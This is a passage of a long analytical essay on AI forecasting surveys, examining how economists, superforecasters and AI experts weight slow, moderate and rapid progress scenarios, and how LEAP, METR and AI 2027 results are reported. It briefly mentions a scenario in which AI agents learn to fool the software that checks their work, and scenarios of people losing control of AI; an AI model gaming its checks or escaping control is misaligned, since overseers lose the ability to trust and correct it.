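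The superforecasters' wealth forecasts err in the other direction. Their median forecast was 72.2 percent after slow progress and 75.0 percent after either moderate or rapid progress, so the split between moderate and rapid doesn't affect the overall forecast. They put a weight of 45 percent on slow progress, so their overall forecast should be 73.7 percent. They gave 74.5 percent, which would require a weight of only 18 percent on slow progress.

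The public's overall forecast of growth from 2045 to 2049 was 3.0 percent, closer to the 2.9 percent implied by all three scenarios than to the 2.6 percent implied when the rapid-progress scenario is left out. But their forecast for wealth in 2050 was 75.0 percent, closer to the 74.8 percent implied without that scenario than to the 75.7 percent implied by all three.

If people consistently neglected unlikely scenarios, most of these discrepancies should go in the same direction. They do for the AI experts but not for the superforecasters, and for the economists the direction depends on the question.

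### Why the group medians cannot settle it

Even if every forecaster is coherent, a group can appear to give a scenario less weight in its overall forecast than it assigned to that scenario. Suppose that three people consider only slow and rapid progress, and that all of them expect growth of 2 percent after slow progress. The first gives rapid progress a weight of 10 percent and expects it to bring growth of 3 percent. The second gives it 20 percent and expects growth of 4 percent, and the third gives it 90 percent and expects growth of 10 percent. Their overall forecasts should be 2.1, 2.4 and 9.2 percent, with a median of 2.4 percent.

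The average weight on rapid progress is 40 percent and the median forecast for it is 4 percent. Combining these gives 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.8 percent. Each forecaster used their full weight on rapid progress, but comparing this result with the actual median of 2.4 percent would make it seem that they used only half. This happens because the third forecaster greatly affects the average weight but barely affects the medians.

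The AI experts could easily be such a group. A quarter of them expected overall growth of 5.5 percent or more in 2045 to 2049, while another quarter expected 2.1 percent or less. If the people who expected the most growth also thought rapid progress most likely, the apparent loss of weight would be at least partly illusory.

Single-scenario reasoning is just as hard to detect in a median, because each person would reason from the scenario they think most likely. If 60 out of 100 economists thought moderate progress most likely, 40 thought slow progress most likely, and each reported the growth rate for that scenario, the median would be 2.6 percent. If 51 of them thought slow progress most likely, the median would be 2.0 percent. We cannot tell from the average weights how many people think each scenario most likely. Among the superforecasters, slow progress has the highest average weight,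 but moderate progress has the highest median weight.

Individual answers could settle much of this, and Karger and colleagues have them. For each respondent, they could calculate the share of her weight on rapid progress that reached her overall forecast:

share used = (overall forecast − implied forecast without rapid) ÷ (implied forecast with all scenarios − implied forecast without rapid).

A share of 1 means that a respondent used all of the weight she gave to rapid progress, and 0 means that she used none. Suppose she gives the three scenarios weights of 40, 40 and 20 percent, with rapid progress last, and expects growth of 2, 3 and 10 percent. Her implied forecast is 4 percent when rapid progress is included in the average and 2.5 percent when it is left out. If her overall forecast is 3 percent, she has used a third of the weight.

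This measure is almost useless for people who expect similar growth in every scenario, because the denominator is then close to zero. For the economists' medians, for example, the share used is about −2.4 if their overall forecast is 2.0 percent, the bottom of its confidence interval, and 3.5 if it is 2.8 percent, the top. The most informative respondents would be those who gave rapid progress a substantial weight and a growth rate far above their other forecasts. There may not be many of them, and an analysis of their answers would still have to account for the difference between means and medians, since the survey asked for medians.

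In the one comparison between individuals that Karger and colleagues report, economists who gave rapid progress an above-median probability tended to have slightly higher overall growth forecasts. We should expect a slight difference if they used their scenario weights in making these forecasts. An economist at the upper quartile gave rapid progress a 20 percent probability, and one at the lower quartile gave it 6.7 percent. Since rapid progress adds only about one percentage point to growth compared with the other scenarios, that gap should change the overall forecast by about 0.13 points. But economists who are optimistic about AI may also be optimistic about growth for other reasons, which would produce the same pattern.

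### A second survey with more weight on rapid progress

Another way to look for lost weight is to see what happens when a group gives rapid progress more weight. Between 9 February and 2 March 2026, Karger and colleagues asked the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI experts, a shorter version of their questions. The median economist in LEAP gave rapid progress 20 percent, compared with 10 percent in the main survey, and slow progress 25 percent, compared with 40 percent.

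The overall forecast for growth from 2025 to 2029 was still 2.5 percent. This does not show that the extra weight was left out of the forecast, because its expected effect is small. Applying the LEAP weights to the economists' conditional forecasts in the main survey raises the implied forecast by about 0.16 percentage points, a difference that could disappear when people round their answers.

The top of the range should be more sensitive to the scenario weights, and the economists' median 90th percentile for overall growth did rise, from 4 to 5 percent. But the public's rose more, from 3.9 to 5.2 percent, although its median weight on rapid progress had barely changed. Something else, such as the shorter questionnaire, may have widened the ranges. The two surveys also had different samples, so the comparison does not show how any individual's forecast changed when their weights did.

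### Answers that do not fit together

Before publishing, the researchers checked the answers for contradictions and let respondents revise them. They report that the revisions barely changed the group results. If respondents neglected the rapid-progress scenario when making growth forecasts like the economists', such a check would probably miss it, because leaving that scenario out lowers the economists' implied forecast by only 0.14 points.

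The variance test is stricter, and a forecaster who set an overall range without thinking about rapid progress could easily fail it. The paper's text gives a failure rate of 11 to 21 percent for the economists, but its table of excluded forecasts gives 6 to 16 percent. The same table gives 10 to 30 percent for AI experts, 0 to 17 percent for superforecasters and 22 to 42 percent for the public.

The ranking is roughly what we would expect if practice with probabilities helps. Poorly fitting curves can also cause failures, but they would not obviously affect the public more than they affect superforecasters.

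The AI experts' median answers for 2045 to 2049 are also difficult to reconcile with one another. Their median 90th percentile for overall growth was 5.3 percent, which leaves a 10 percent chance of higher growth. Their median forecast after rapid progress was also 5.3 percent. If half of the rapid outcomes lie above that level, and rapid progress has a weight of 16 percent, those outcomes account for 8 of the 10 percentage points. That leaves only 2 points for the slow and moderate scenarios, which have a combined weight of 84 percent. This is hard to believe, because the median forecast after moderate progress was already 4 percent. Either many of the AI experts made their overall ranges too narrow, or the medians again combine people with very different views.

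The survey may understate how much ordinary forecasts underweight unlikely outcomes, because its respondents wrote down a weight for every scenario, had hours to think, and could correct contradictions.

### Why rapid progress adds so little to growth

Even if every economist gave rapid progress the full 14 percent weight, it would have little effect on the overall forecast, because they expect it to raise growth only to 3.3 percent. Predicting low growth under rapid progress is different from neglecting that scenario, and the economists gave reasons for their prediction.

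Their most common reason was that technologies spread slowly. They noted that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity measurably. They also expected ageing populations, trade wars and falling immigration to offset some of the gains, and shortages of energy, chips and data centres to limit how fast companies could use AI. In their summary for general readers, Karger and colleagues add that some economists doubted whether a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, since none has done so before.

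Some economists also thought that rapid progress could go very badly. One wrote that humanity might lose control of AI or of global stability, and that the resulting destruction could reduce growth to zero. A forecaster who thinks that rapid progress could bring either a boom or a collapse may reasonably give a middling median growth forecast for that scenario. Her growth forecast is then a poor way to tell whether she has neglected the scenario, because the two extremes partly cancel.

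Karger and colleagues suggest another explanation, that respondents relied too heavily on the historical data shown next to the questions. This would pull the forecast for rapid progress towards past growth, so the scenario would keep its 14 percent weight but lose most of its effect. The researchers could measure this by hiding the data from a random half of respondents. Without that experiment, we cannot distinguish excessive reliance on history from a reasonable judgement that history is the best guide.

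Bayesian Investor, a superforecaster who took part in both surveys, is sure that the other respondents relied on it too much. In the blog post *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026), the forecaster published the LEAP answers, giving slow progress 3 percent, moderate progress 48 percent and rapid progress 49 percent. The forecaster also predicted growth of 32 percent a year from 2030 to 2050, with an 80 percent range of 11 to 85 percent.

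At 32 percent annual growth, the economy would be about 258 times as large after 20 years, compared with 1.6 times as large at 2.5 percent. Suppose the other 53 superforecasters in LEAP had all predicted 2.5 percent. The median would still be 2.5 percent, and the average growth rate would rise only to 3.0 percent. But the average predicted size of the economy in 2050 would be 6.4 times its size in 2030, almost entirely because of one person's forecast. Whether to use the average depends on how seriously one takes that 32 percent forecast.

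Bayesian Investor argues that human-level AI would act like rapid population growth, because the supply of workers would no longer limit the economy. The post suggests that many respondents imagined fast progress until 2030 and then effectively a halt. The scenarios leave room for this because they describe AI only up to 2030, while half of the forecasts are about 2050. The post also questions the sample. The researchers found about 2,200 names at AI companies, before removing duplicates, and 30 people took part. Those who saw the largest effects of AI may have been too busy to answer. This is plausible but unproven, and people with strong views about AI could equally have been the most willing to spend a day on such a survey.

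### Disagreement about AI or about the economy

The dissenting superforecaster disagrees with the economists about both the chance of rapid progress and what would follow from it. A forecast depends heavily on the scenario weights if people mostly disagree about which scenario will occur, but better weights will not help much if the disagreement is mostly about what happens within each scenario.

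Tom Cunningham, in *Forecasts of AI and Economic Growth* (2025), compared published forecasts and concluded that forecasters disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion by dividing the variance of their respondents' forecasts into four parts. The parts for the economists' forecasts of growth from 2025 to 2029 are as follows.

| Source of variance | Share of total |
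|---|---|
| Each forecaster's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between forecasters about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each forecaster's own uncertainty about which scenario will occur | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between forecasters about which scenario will occur | 0.3% |

Disagreement about growth within a scenario is about 50 times as large as disagreement about which scenario will occur. For labour force participation in 2050, the shares are 39.7 percent for disagreement within a scenario and 0.2 percent for disagreement about which scenario will occur.

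This result depends on the respondents' modest expectations for rapid progress. If the scenario hardly affects growth, two people can disagree completely about AI and still give almost the same growth forecast. The researchers illustrate their method with invented numbers that produce the opposite result. One forecaster expects 8 percent growth under rapid progress and gives that scenario a weight of 40 percent, while the other expects 6 percent growth and gives it a weight of 10 percent. Both expect growth of about 2 percent otherwise. Differences between scenarios then account for 89 percent of the variance, and the forecasters disagree more about the scenario than about growth within it. Cunningham could therefore be right about the wider debate, which includes people who expect explosive growth, while Karger and colleagues are right about the economists they surveyed.

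The researchers asked for percentiles only for the overall forecast and for rapid progress, so they had to treat slow and moderate progress as one scenario, which also makes disagreement about AI look smaller. An economist who is sure of slow progress and one who is sure of moderate progress count as agreeing about AI, and any difference in their growth forecasts counts as disagreement about economics. A quarter of the economists gave slow progress a weight of 17 percent or less, and a quarter gave it 60 percent or more. Since moderate progress adds 0.6 points to growth, a rough calculation suggests that this difference in weights accounts for about 2 percent of the total variance. Counting it as disagreement about AI would reduce the ratio from about 50 to 1 to about 6 to 1. The conclusion about the economists would still hold, but by a smaller margin.

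Respondents may also have imagined different things under the same scenario name. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this but think the effect was limited, because people who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in cognitive tasks and slower progress in robotics. Bayesian Investor accepts that differences in assumptions about AI in 2030 were probably small, but argues that they become large for later years. Bayesian Investor also objects to separating AI's abilities from the speed at which companies adopt it. If AI can set up and run new companies, adoption no longer has to wait for existing ones to change, so a disagreement about adoption is partly a disagreement about what AI can do.

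The researchers capped growth rates in the pooled distributions at 10 percent a year so that a few extreme answers would not dominate the variance. The cap affects a substantial minority of the AI experts, at least a quarter of whom gave a median of 10 percent or more for growth from 2045 to 2049 after rapid progress. It can also greatly reduce the variance. If a pooled forecast put 1 percent of its probability on growth of 30 percent, that outcome would contribute about 0.6 to the variance with the cap and 7.6 without it. For comparison, the economists' variance for 2025 to 2029 is about 2.2. A cap is a sensible way to summarise what most respondents think, but it removes much of the information about the most extreme futures. The headline results are each group's medians, which do not use the cap but are also insensitive to extreme answers.

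### A pilot with more extreme outcomes

A smaller study asked about outcomes that depend much more on AI. In 2025, METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed ten superforecasters and eight people with experience of AI research or forecasting. The main question was whether AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029.

The survey defined progress in terms of effective compute, which accounts for both computing power and better algorithms. If a developer doubles its computing power and new algorithms halve the amount needed for a given performance, effective compute quadruples. Progress counts as three times as fast if effective compute grows by as much in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The experts gave this a median probability of 20 percent, and the superforecasters gave it 8 percent.

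The participants then made forecasts conditional on evaluations showing AI outperforming human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects. The superforecasters' median rose to 18 percent and the experts' to 20.5 percent, which removed most of the disagreement between the groups.

The experts' two medians, 20 percent overall and 20.5 percent if AI passes the test, are oddly close, however. If an expert gave both answers and thought AI had a 50 percent chance of passing, she would have to believe that progress has a 19.5 percent chance of tripling in speed even if AI fails, because the overall probability would be the average of the two cases. It would be surprising if the ability being tested made so little difference. But with eight people, a median is the midpoint between the fourth and fifth answers, so these two medians may not describe any single expert. METR warns that some of the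 group figures are fragile because participants' answers differed by several orders of magnitude on several questions.

The groups were much further apart on extreme events, such as global energy use doubling or halving within a year, or a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. The superforecasters' median estimate was below 0.5 percent for each of four such events, while the experts' was above 18 percent. Both groups' estimates rose under the assumption that progress became three or even ten times as fast, but the gap did not close.

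The arithmetic is a more useful check on event probabilities than on growth forecasts, because an event's overall probability can never be lower than a scenario's weight multiplied by the event's probability in that scenario. A superforecaster who gives faster progress an 8 percent chance, and an energy shock over the same period a 0.5 percent chance overall, can give the shock at most a 6 percent chance if progress speeds up. If she gave it 30 percent, her overall estimate would have to be at least 2.4 percent, almost five times what she said. An expert who gives faster progress a 20 percent chance and the shock an 18 percent chance overall is hardly constrained, since her estimate under faster progress could be as high as 90 percent.

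The groups in the pilot still disagreed about the effects of AI after assuming the same rate of progress, which seems to support Karger and colleagues. But their written explanations show that they had different ideas of what that rate meant. The experts generally thought that such fast progress would mean artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can do, while the superforecasters were divided on whether it would.

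## What published AI scenarios include and leave out

The forecasters in METR's pilot disagreed partly because they pictured different things when they read the same words. Readers of published AI scenarios have the same problem, usually with less explanation. To base a forecast on a scenario, they need to know which trajectories it includes, how likely its writers think it is, and what the writers have derived from it, but a headline rarely includes all of this.

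### How slow is slow progress?

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has asked its members about slow, moderate and rapid progress since its first survey in 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported the first results from the panel of 339 experts. The average expert saw a 23 percent chance of rapid progress by 2030 and a 28 percent chance of the slow scenario, which the paper summarized as progress that would "plateau at close-to-current levels". That leaves 49 percent for moderate progress.

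The slow-progress scenario the panelists read doesn't sound much like a plateau. It is essentially the one from the economists' survey, in which AI does day-long software jobs and robots unload dishwashers. AI can also resolve most customer complaints, make a three-minute song as good as a major record label's, and handle any well-defined hour-long task at home as well as a competent human assistant.

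Within days, Yarrow Bouchard's *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objected that even the slow scenario is "either nearly AGI [artificial general intelligence] or AGI outright", and that panelists had no way to choose anything slower. Bouchard wanted the lowest scenario to be one in which AI more or less stagnates until 2031.

One of the LEAP report's authors replied that others had made the opposite complaint, that AI had already reached the slow scenario in 2025.

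Both complaints are understandable, because the description combines tasks of very different difficulty. The software part now looks modest. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), METR found in May 2026 that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could complete software tasks that take an expert about three hours, with 80 percent success. The slow scenario involves longer tasks but requires only 50 percent success. The robot part looks harder. Bouchard noted that forecasters on the website Metaculus did not expect a reliable, general household robot until mid-2032, though the comparison is loose because the robot in the slow scenario works only in some homes and occasionally needs human help. Still, a panelist who expected excellent software but no useful robots by 2030 had to decide how much weight to give each part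 of the description.

Bouchard also worried about anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the starting point a question supplies. If the lowest option already includes large advances, panelists may treat those advances as the minimum to expect. Nobody can tell from the answers whether this happened, because they all come from one version of the question. Bouchard cited a survey in which AI researchers' median date for very capable AI was 69 years later when the question asked about automating all "occupations" instead of all "tasks". The LEAP author agreed that framing matters and said that the panel's surveys include experiments to test for it.

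### What a "best match" includes

The author's main defence was that this question, like the one in the economists' survey, required only the best match, so panelists who expected less progress than the slow scenario described could still choose it.

AI's abilities at the end of 2030 could be placed on a scale where 0 means no improvement since 2025. If the descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress are at 2, 5 and 8, a panelist who picks the nearest description will choose slow for anything below 3.5 and rapid for anything above 6.5. Slow progress then includes no improvement at all, and rapid progress includes an outcome at 20, which none of the descriptions covers.

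The boundaries also depend on where the organisers place the descriptions. If they had followed Bouchard's advice and moved the slow scenario from 2 to 0, the boundary between slow and moderate would have fallen from 3.5 to 2.5. Worlds between those points would have counted as moderate instead of slow, and the weight on slow progress would have dropped without anyone becoming more optimistic about AI.

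The LEAP author accepted that the question "was not designed to capture the extreme possibilities" and would not use it to study them. Adding scenarios would have made the survey longer, and tired respondents give worse answers. Leaving them out was a reasonable trade-off, but the published summary did not mention it. The author promised to add the words "best matching" to the results.

Those words matter for the rapid scenario, in which a single AI agent can write a novel worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. On the imaginary scale, a world at 7 counts as rapid progress even though it falls short of that description. The 23 percent therefore covers some worlds that are less dramatic than the one panelists read about and some that are far more dramatic. A reader cannot tell how much of it belongs to each.

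LEAP also asked experts how AI's effect on society by 2040 will compare with that of past technologies, using a scale by the forecaster Nate Silver that keeps the extreme outcomes separate. In April and May 2026, the experts gave an average of 35 percent to level 8, which includes electricity, 24 percent to level 9, which includes agriculture, and 11 percent to level 10, which puts AI on a par with the rise of humans. Level 8 is the most likely single level, but levels 9 and 10 together are just as likely. A summary that said only that experts expect AI to matter about as much as electricity would leave out these larger effects.

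### When a share of votes becomes a probability

People took longer to notice another problem with the LEAP question. It asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario when looking back from the end of 2030, not how probable each scenario was. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues then reported the predicted shares as probabilities.

A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55 percent of the vote may be 90 percent sure that the candidate will win. Bouchard used a comparison like this to argue that the panel's predicted shares don't show how likely anyone thought rapid progress was. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the pseudonymous writer titotal calculated how far apart the predicted share and the probability could be.

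Let P be a panelist's probability of rapid progress. Let a be the share of the panel that she expects to choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and b the share she expects to choose it if progress is slower. The average share she should expect is

s = P × a + (1 − P) × b.

In titotal's example, a forecaster gives rapid progress a 23 percent probability (P). She expects a share of about 86 percent if it happens (a) and about 20 percent if it doesn't (b). Her expected share is 35 percent, well above her probability of rapid progress. That is her best answer if the organisers score by squared error, as titotal reports they do, but under absolute error it would be 20 percent, the share she expects in the likelier case.

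Working backwards from a reported share is harder, because the organisers did not ask for a or b. Rearranging the equation gives

P = (s − b) ÷ (a − b).

If a panelist predicts that 23 percent of the panel will choose "rapid", and she has the same view of the panel as in titotal's example, her probability of rapid progress must be only about 5 percent. If she instead expects just 5 percent of the panel to choose "rapid" wrongly, her probability is 22 percent. If she also thinks that only 60 percent of the panel would recognise rapid progress, her probability is 33 percent. The predicted share equals her probability if she expects the panel to be unanimous and correct, or its two kinds of mistake to cancel out.

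This assumes that panelists answered the question as written, and many may not have. The descriptions of the three scenarios run to several pages, with no reminder of the question at the end. One superforecaster, David Mathers, said that he had misread it. If everyone had read it as asking for a probability, the original report would have been nearly right. Nobody knows how many did, so the 23 percent could mix two kinds of answer.

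The institute asked about the panel because people may disagree, even in 2030, about which scenario occurred. Nobody could then score a forecast of the scenario itself, but anyone can count the panel's answers. Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the report, added that the wording separates a stubborn person's own opinion from her prediction of what other experts will think. titotal replied that one question cannot do this. Two people might both predict that 50 percent of the panel will choose rapid progress, one because she thinks rapid progress is 50 percent likely and trusts the panel, and the other because she thinks the panel will choose at random. Asking for the probability directly, along with a second question that can be scored, would distinguish them.

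By early December 2025, the institute had rewritten the result to describe 23 percent as the share of panelists whom the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario. Karger objected that the error did not much affect the report's five main findings, and titotal agreed that it did not invalidate the rest of the report. The error concerned one of 18 questions, though probably the one most likely to be quoted. The economists' survey by Karger and colleagues avoids this confusion by asking for a probability.

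### Forecasts that come without weights

LEAP has since used the scenarios to ask about other outcomes. In May and June 2026, it asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe in which more than a tenth of the world's population would die within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers.

| Chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
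|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Rapid divided by slow | 12.5 | 5 | 5 |

The summary's main claim is that rapid progress makes a catastrophe roughly five times as likely. That ratio fits the two later dates but is too low for 2030. More importantly, readers need the overall probability of a catastrophe to judge how worried to be, and the summary gives neither scenario weights nor a figure for moderate progress.

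She can make a rough estimate by using the panel's 2025 shares as weights, despite their faults. If the risk under moderate progress lies somewhere between the other two, the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 is at least

0.28 × 2 + 0.49 × 2 + 0.23 × 10 = 3.8 percent,

and at most 7.8 percent. Rapid progress contributes 2.3 points, or between 30 and 60 percent of the total risk. These figures combine medians with average shares, so they may not match the view of any actual expert, but they are closer to an overall forecast than either 2 or 10 percent.

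The rapid scenario also covers worlds much faster than the one described, and a panelist who overlooks them can underestimate the risk. Suppose she thinks a world like the one described has a 5 percent chance of catastrophe and a much faster one has a 55 percent chance. If the faster world accounts for a tenth of her probability for the rapid category, her answer for the whole category should be 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 55 = 10 percent. If she considers only the described world, she will answer 5 percent and leave out half the risk, even if she gives rapid progress the right weight.

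The panel's next survey was about benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* begins with over a million fewer deaths a year from diseases such as malaria, a 10-year jump in life expectancy and a doubling of economic growth in advanced economies. All of these assume rapid progress. The 10-year jump is the difference between two forecasts of US life expectancy in 2100, 95 years if progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. Life expectancy in 2023 was 79. The overall forecast would be about 87 to 92 years if the scenarios were weighted by the 2025 shares and the figure for moderate progress fell somewhere between the other two.

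The title includes the condition, so the institute has not misled anyone. But readers can easily drop the condition when they repeat the numbers. A reader who does this would expect 500,000 deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050, although the same experts expect 1.65 million if progress is slow.

### One year in the title of AI 2027

LEAP's three categories are so broad that readers can't be sure what is in them. AI 2027 describes a single trajectory month by month and leaves out nearly all others.

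Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) aimed for predictive accuracy in *AI 2027* and describe its scenario as their best guess, but also as "one of many possible futures". They wrote it one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and started again. In November 2025, they added a note clarifying that they do not know exactly when AGI will arrive. At publication, 2027 was their modal year for its arrival, and their medians were "somewhat longer".

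For Kokotajlo, whose median was 2028, the difference was small. For his co-author Scott Alexander, it seems to be much larger. Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *My AI Opinions* defines AGI as AI that could do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs. He gives it a 25 percent chance of arriving by 2027, 50 percent by 2034 and 75 percent by 2045. He may have changed his mind since helping to write AI 2027, and the definitions may differ, but on these numbers he thinks there is about a 75 percent chance that AGI will arrive later than it does in the story.

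The most likely year can still be unlikely. Alexander's figures imply a 25 percent probability for 2028 through 2034, an average of 3.6 percent a year, and less per year after that. If he spread the probability evenly within each of those periods, 2027 would need only 4 percent to be more likely than any later year. To be his modal year, it would also have to be more likely than any earlier year included in the first 25 percent. The note gives 2027 as the authors' mode, but not how probable they thought it was.

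AI 2027 has one ending in which the race to build more powerful AI continues and another in which it slows down. It includes the second to show a more hopeful outcome "starting from roughly the same premises", so both endings follow from the same very fast progress. Neither covers a world in which AGI arrives in 2034, or after 2045, even though Alexander puts three quarters of his probability on the years after 2027.

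The case for keeping a single year is that people can check the claims in a dated story. Kokotajlo and colleagues complain that claims about the future are often frustratingly vague, and they wanted theirs to be as concrete as possible. This concreteness allowed Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, to estimate progress at first at about 65 percent of the predicted pace and later at 75 percent. A story that covered every arrival date from 2026 to 2060 would have been impossible to grade this way, and few people would have read it to the end.

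Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, reports that AI 2027 spread rapidly, that people debated it in Washington, and that insiders at AI companies dissected it. The article describes it as a detailed, month-by-month forecast of how the race to build superhuman AI might end. That description is accurate but omits the authors' later medians. The authors published their clarification more than seven months after the scenario, and anyone who has heard only the title still knows just one date.

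A short table beside the story could have given each author's median, probability for 2027, and probability of AGI after 2040 without making the story less concrete. The table might have weakened the story's effect, since a scenario with a stated probability of 10 percent, for example, is easier to dismiss. But an author who leaves out the number for that reason is relying on readers to overestimate the probability.

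In July 2026, the same team published a sequel, AI 2040: Plan A, which describes how humanity could avoid a catastrophe. Qubit reports that the team calls its scenarios strategic, not prophetic. The team now expects AI companies to build systems smarter than people, probably within the next one to ten years. Its members put the chance that AI with goals different from ours would cause human extinction at between 10 and 30 percent. AI 2027 has two endings: people lose control of AI, or they end up under the power of a few leaders. Someone who read only that scenario might have assumed the endings were equally likely and put the chance of losing control at 50 percent. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because loss of control need not mean extinction, but the difference between them illustrates why readers can't reliably infer probabilities from a pair of endings.

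A probability estimate is less necessary for Plan A than for AI 2027, because Plan A recommends a course of action. Policymakers would still want to know how likely the plan is to work if they follow it.

### Plausible scenarios and the choice of policies

The OECD working paper sorts scenarios into four classes, including one for stalled progress, and gives them no weights. LEAP has three scenarios, and the closest to stalled progress is slow progress, which is a poor match. A reader who divided her probability evenly, without using any evidence about AI, would give accelerating progress 25 percent under the OECD's classes and rapid progress 33 percent under LEAP's scenarios.

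The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* also has a separate scenario for stagnation, "Plateau", in which AI reaches technical limits and remains useful only for narrow purposes. Developers run short of data, and AI agents learn to fool the software that checks their work. Investment in the United States stalls, while Europe gains from smaller, cheaper models. A forecaster who treated this scenario as a slightly slower version of slow progress might get AI's abilities about right but miss the stall in investment.

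Calling a scenario plausible means only that it deserves some attention. Two planners could agree with everything in the OECD paper, including that all four of its classes are plausible, yet one could give stalled progress a 5 percent chance and the other 40 percent. They would then disagree about almost everything that depended on that probability.

*AI risk and policy forecasts from Metaculus and FLI* describes the AI Pathways workshop held by Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit organisation that campaigns on the risks of AI. The workshop brought together professional forecasters and subject experts, and combined a range of plausible scenarios with probabilistic forecasts. The organisers wanted to start identifying which policies would most reduce existential risk from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend.

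That aim requires scenario weights, or at least some way of comparing scenarios, because forecasting each policy's effects within each scenario may not show which policy is better. Suppose one policy would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points under rapid progress and do nothing otherwise, while another would reduce it by 2 points in every scenario. If rapid progress has a weight of 14 percent, as the economists thought, the first policy reduces the overall risk by 1.4 points and the second is better. If the weight is 23 percent, the first reduces it by 2.3 points and is better.

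### The missing fifth of a median date

In all these examples, readers lack a weight they need. LEAP's forecast of when AGI will arrive includes the weight, but readers can easily overlook it.

In the survey of April and May 2026, respondents estimated the probability that more than half of the panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and when this would happen if it does. AGI was defined as a commercially available AI system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance of agreement before 2100 and, if it happens, a median year of 2050.

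According to the institute's summary, most experts expect AGI this century, with a median forecast of 2050. That median is conditional, and the condition itself has an 80 percent chance of being met, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is 40 percent (0.80 × 0.50).

| Year | Chance by then, given agreement before 2100 | Overall chance by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
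| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| End of 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The overall median is the year by which the last column reaches 50 percent. The conditional chance by that year is 0.50 ÷ 0.80 = 62.5 percent, so the overall median is the 62.5th percentile of the conditional distribution, which falls between 2050 and 2065. A straight line between those points gives 2057 or 2058, but the true figure may be a little earlier if the probability per year falls over that period.

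Experts who all report a conditional median of 2050 can have different overall medians, depending on the probability they give to agreement before 2100. If that probability is p, the overall median is at the 0.5/p quantile of the conditional distribution. An expert who put the chance of agreement at two thirds, but otherwise gave the same answers, would have an overall median of 2065. At 50 percent, the overall median would be the end of the century, and at 45 percent, there would be no median date before 2100.

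The calculation treats the group's medians as if they came from one typical expert. The institute could instead calculate an overall median for each respondent and then take the middle one, which might be earlier or later. The missing 20 percent covers cases where AGI arrives after 2100, never arrives, or exists while half the panel refuses to call it AGI.

In the overall figures, AGI has a 20 percent chance of arriving by 2039. In the panel's first forecast, made in 2025, the average expert gave rapid progress a 23 percent chance by the end of 2030. The definition of AGI is not obviously harder to meet than the description of rapid progress, which includes robots that can fix plumbing, and experts raised their estimates of AI's impact between the two forecasts, so one would expect a much higher probability for AGI by 2039 than for rapid progress by 2030.

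Part of the gap may come from comparing medians with an average, since a few experts who are nearly certain of rapid progress can raise an average a lot. Part may also come from the earlier question, which counted near misses as rapid progress and asked for a share of votes. If so, 23 percent is too high for the scenario the panelists read.

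## How AI outcomes once judged unlikely have turned out

Nobody can check the LEAP panel's weight on rapid progress until the end of 2030, but many earlier, shorter-range forecasts about AI can already be checked. In the best-known cases, AI did better than forecasters expected, sometimes reaching results they had given a probability of a few percent. This is some evidence that they gave fast progress too little weight, though weaker evidence than the number of surprises suggests.

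### How many surprises it takes

Outcomes that a calibrated forecaster puts at 5 percent should happen about one time in twenty. If she makes 20 such forecasts on unrelated subjects, the chance that at least one comes true is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent, so a single surprise is normal. The chance of two or more is 26 percent.

Suppose that events she gives a 5 percent chance happen 10 percent of the time, so her estimates are half what they should be. The table shows how hard this error is to detect. The third column gives the smallest number of events that would be suspicious, meaning that a calibrated forecaster would have less than a 5 percent chance of seeing that many or more.

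| Independent 5% forecasts | Events expected if she is calibrated | Events needed for suspicion | Chance of seeing that many if the true rate is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 4 | 13% |
| 100 | 5 | 10 | 55% |
| 200 | 10 | 16 | 86% |

Even with 100 forecasts, the chance of exposing the error is only slightly above 50 percent. Very large errors take far fewer forecasts to detect. If events she gave a 5 percent chance happened half the time, 20 forecasts would almost certainly be enough.

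The table treats AI milestones as independent, but they are correlated. A model that does better on one mathematics test will probably do better on another. In the extreme case, 20 milestones all happen if a single trend continues and none happen if it stops. If the trend has a 5 percent chance of continuing, a calibrated forecaster has a 5 percent chance of being surprised 20 times, and those 20 surprises provide no more evidence than one. *Comparing forecasting track records for AI benchmarking*, which compares forecasting bots with human professionals, calls such correlation an "unsolved and thorny problem" and proposes weighting the questions as a partial correction.

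### The 2022 tournament

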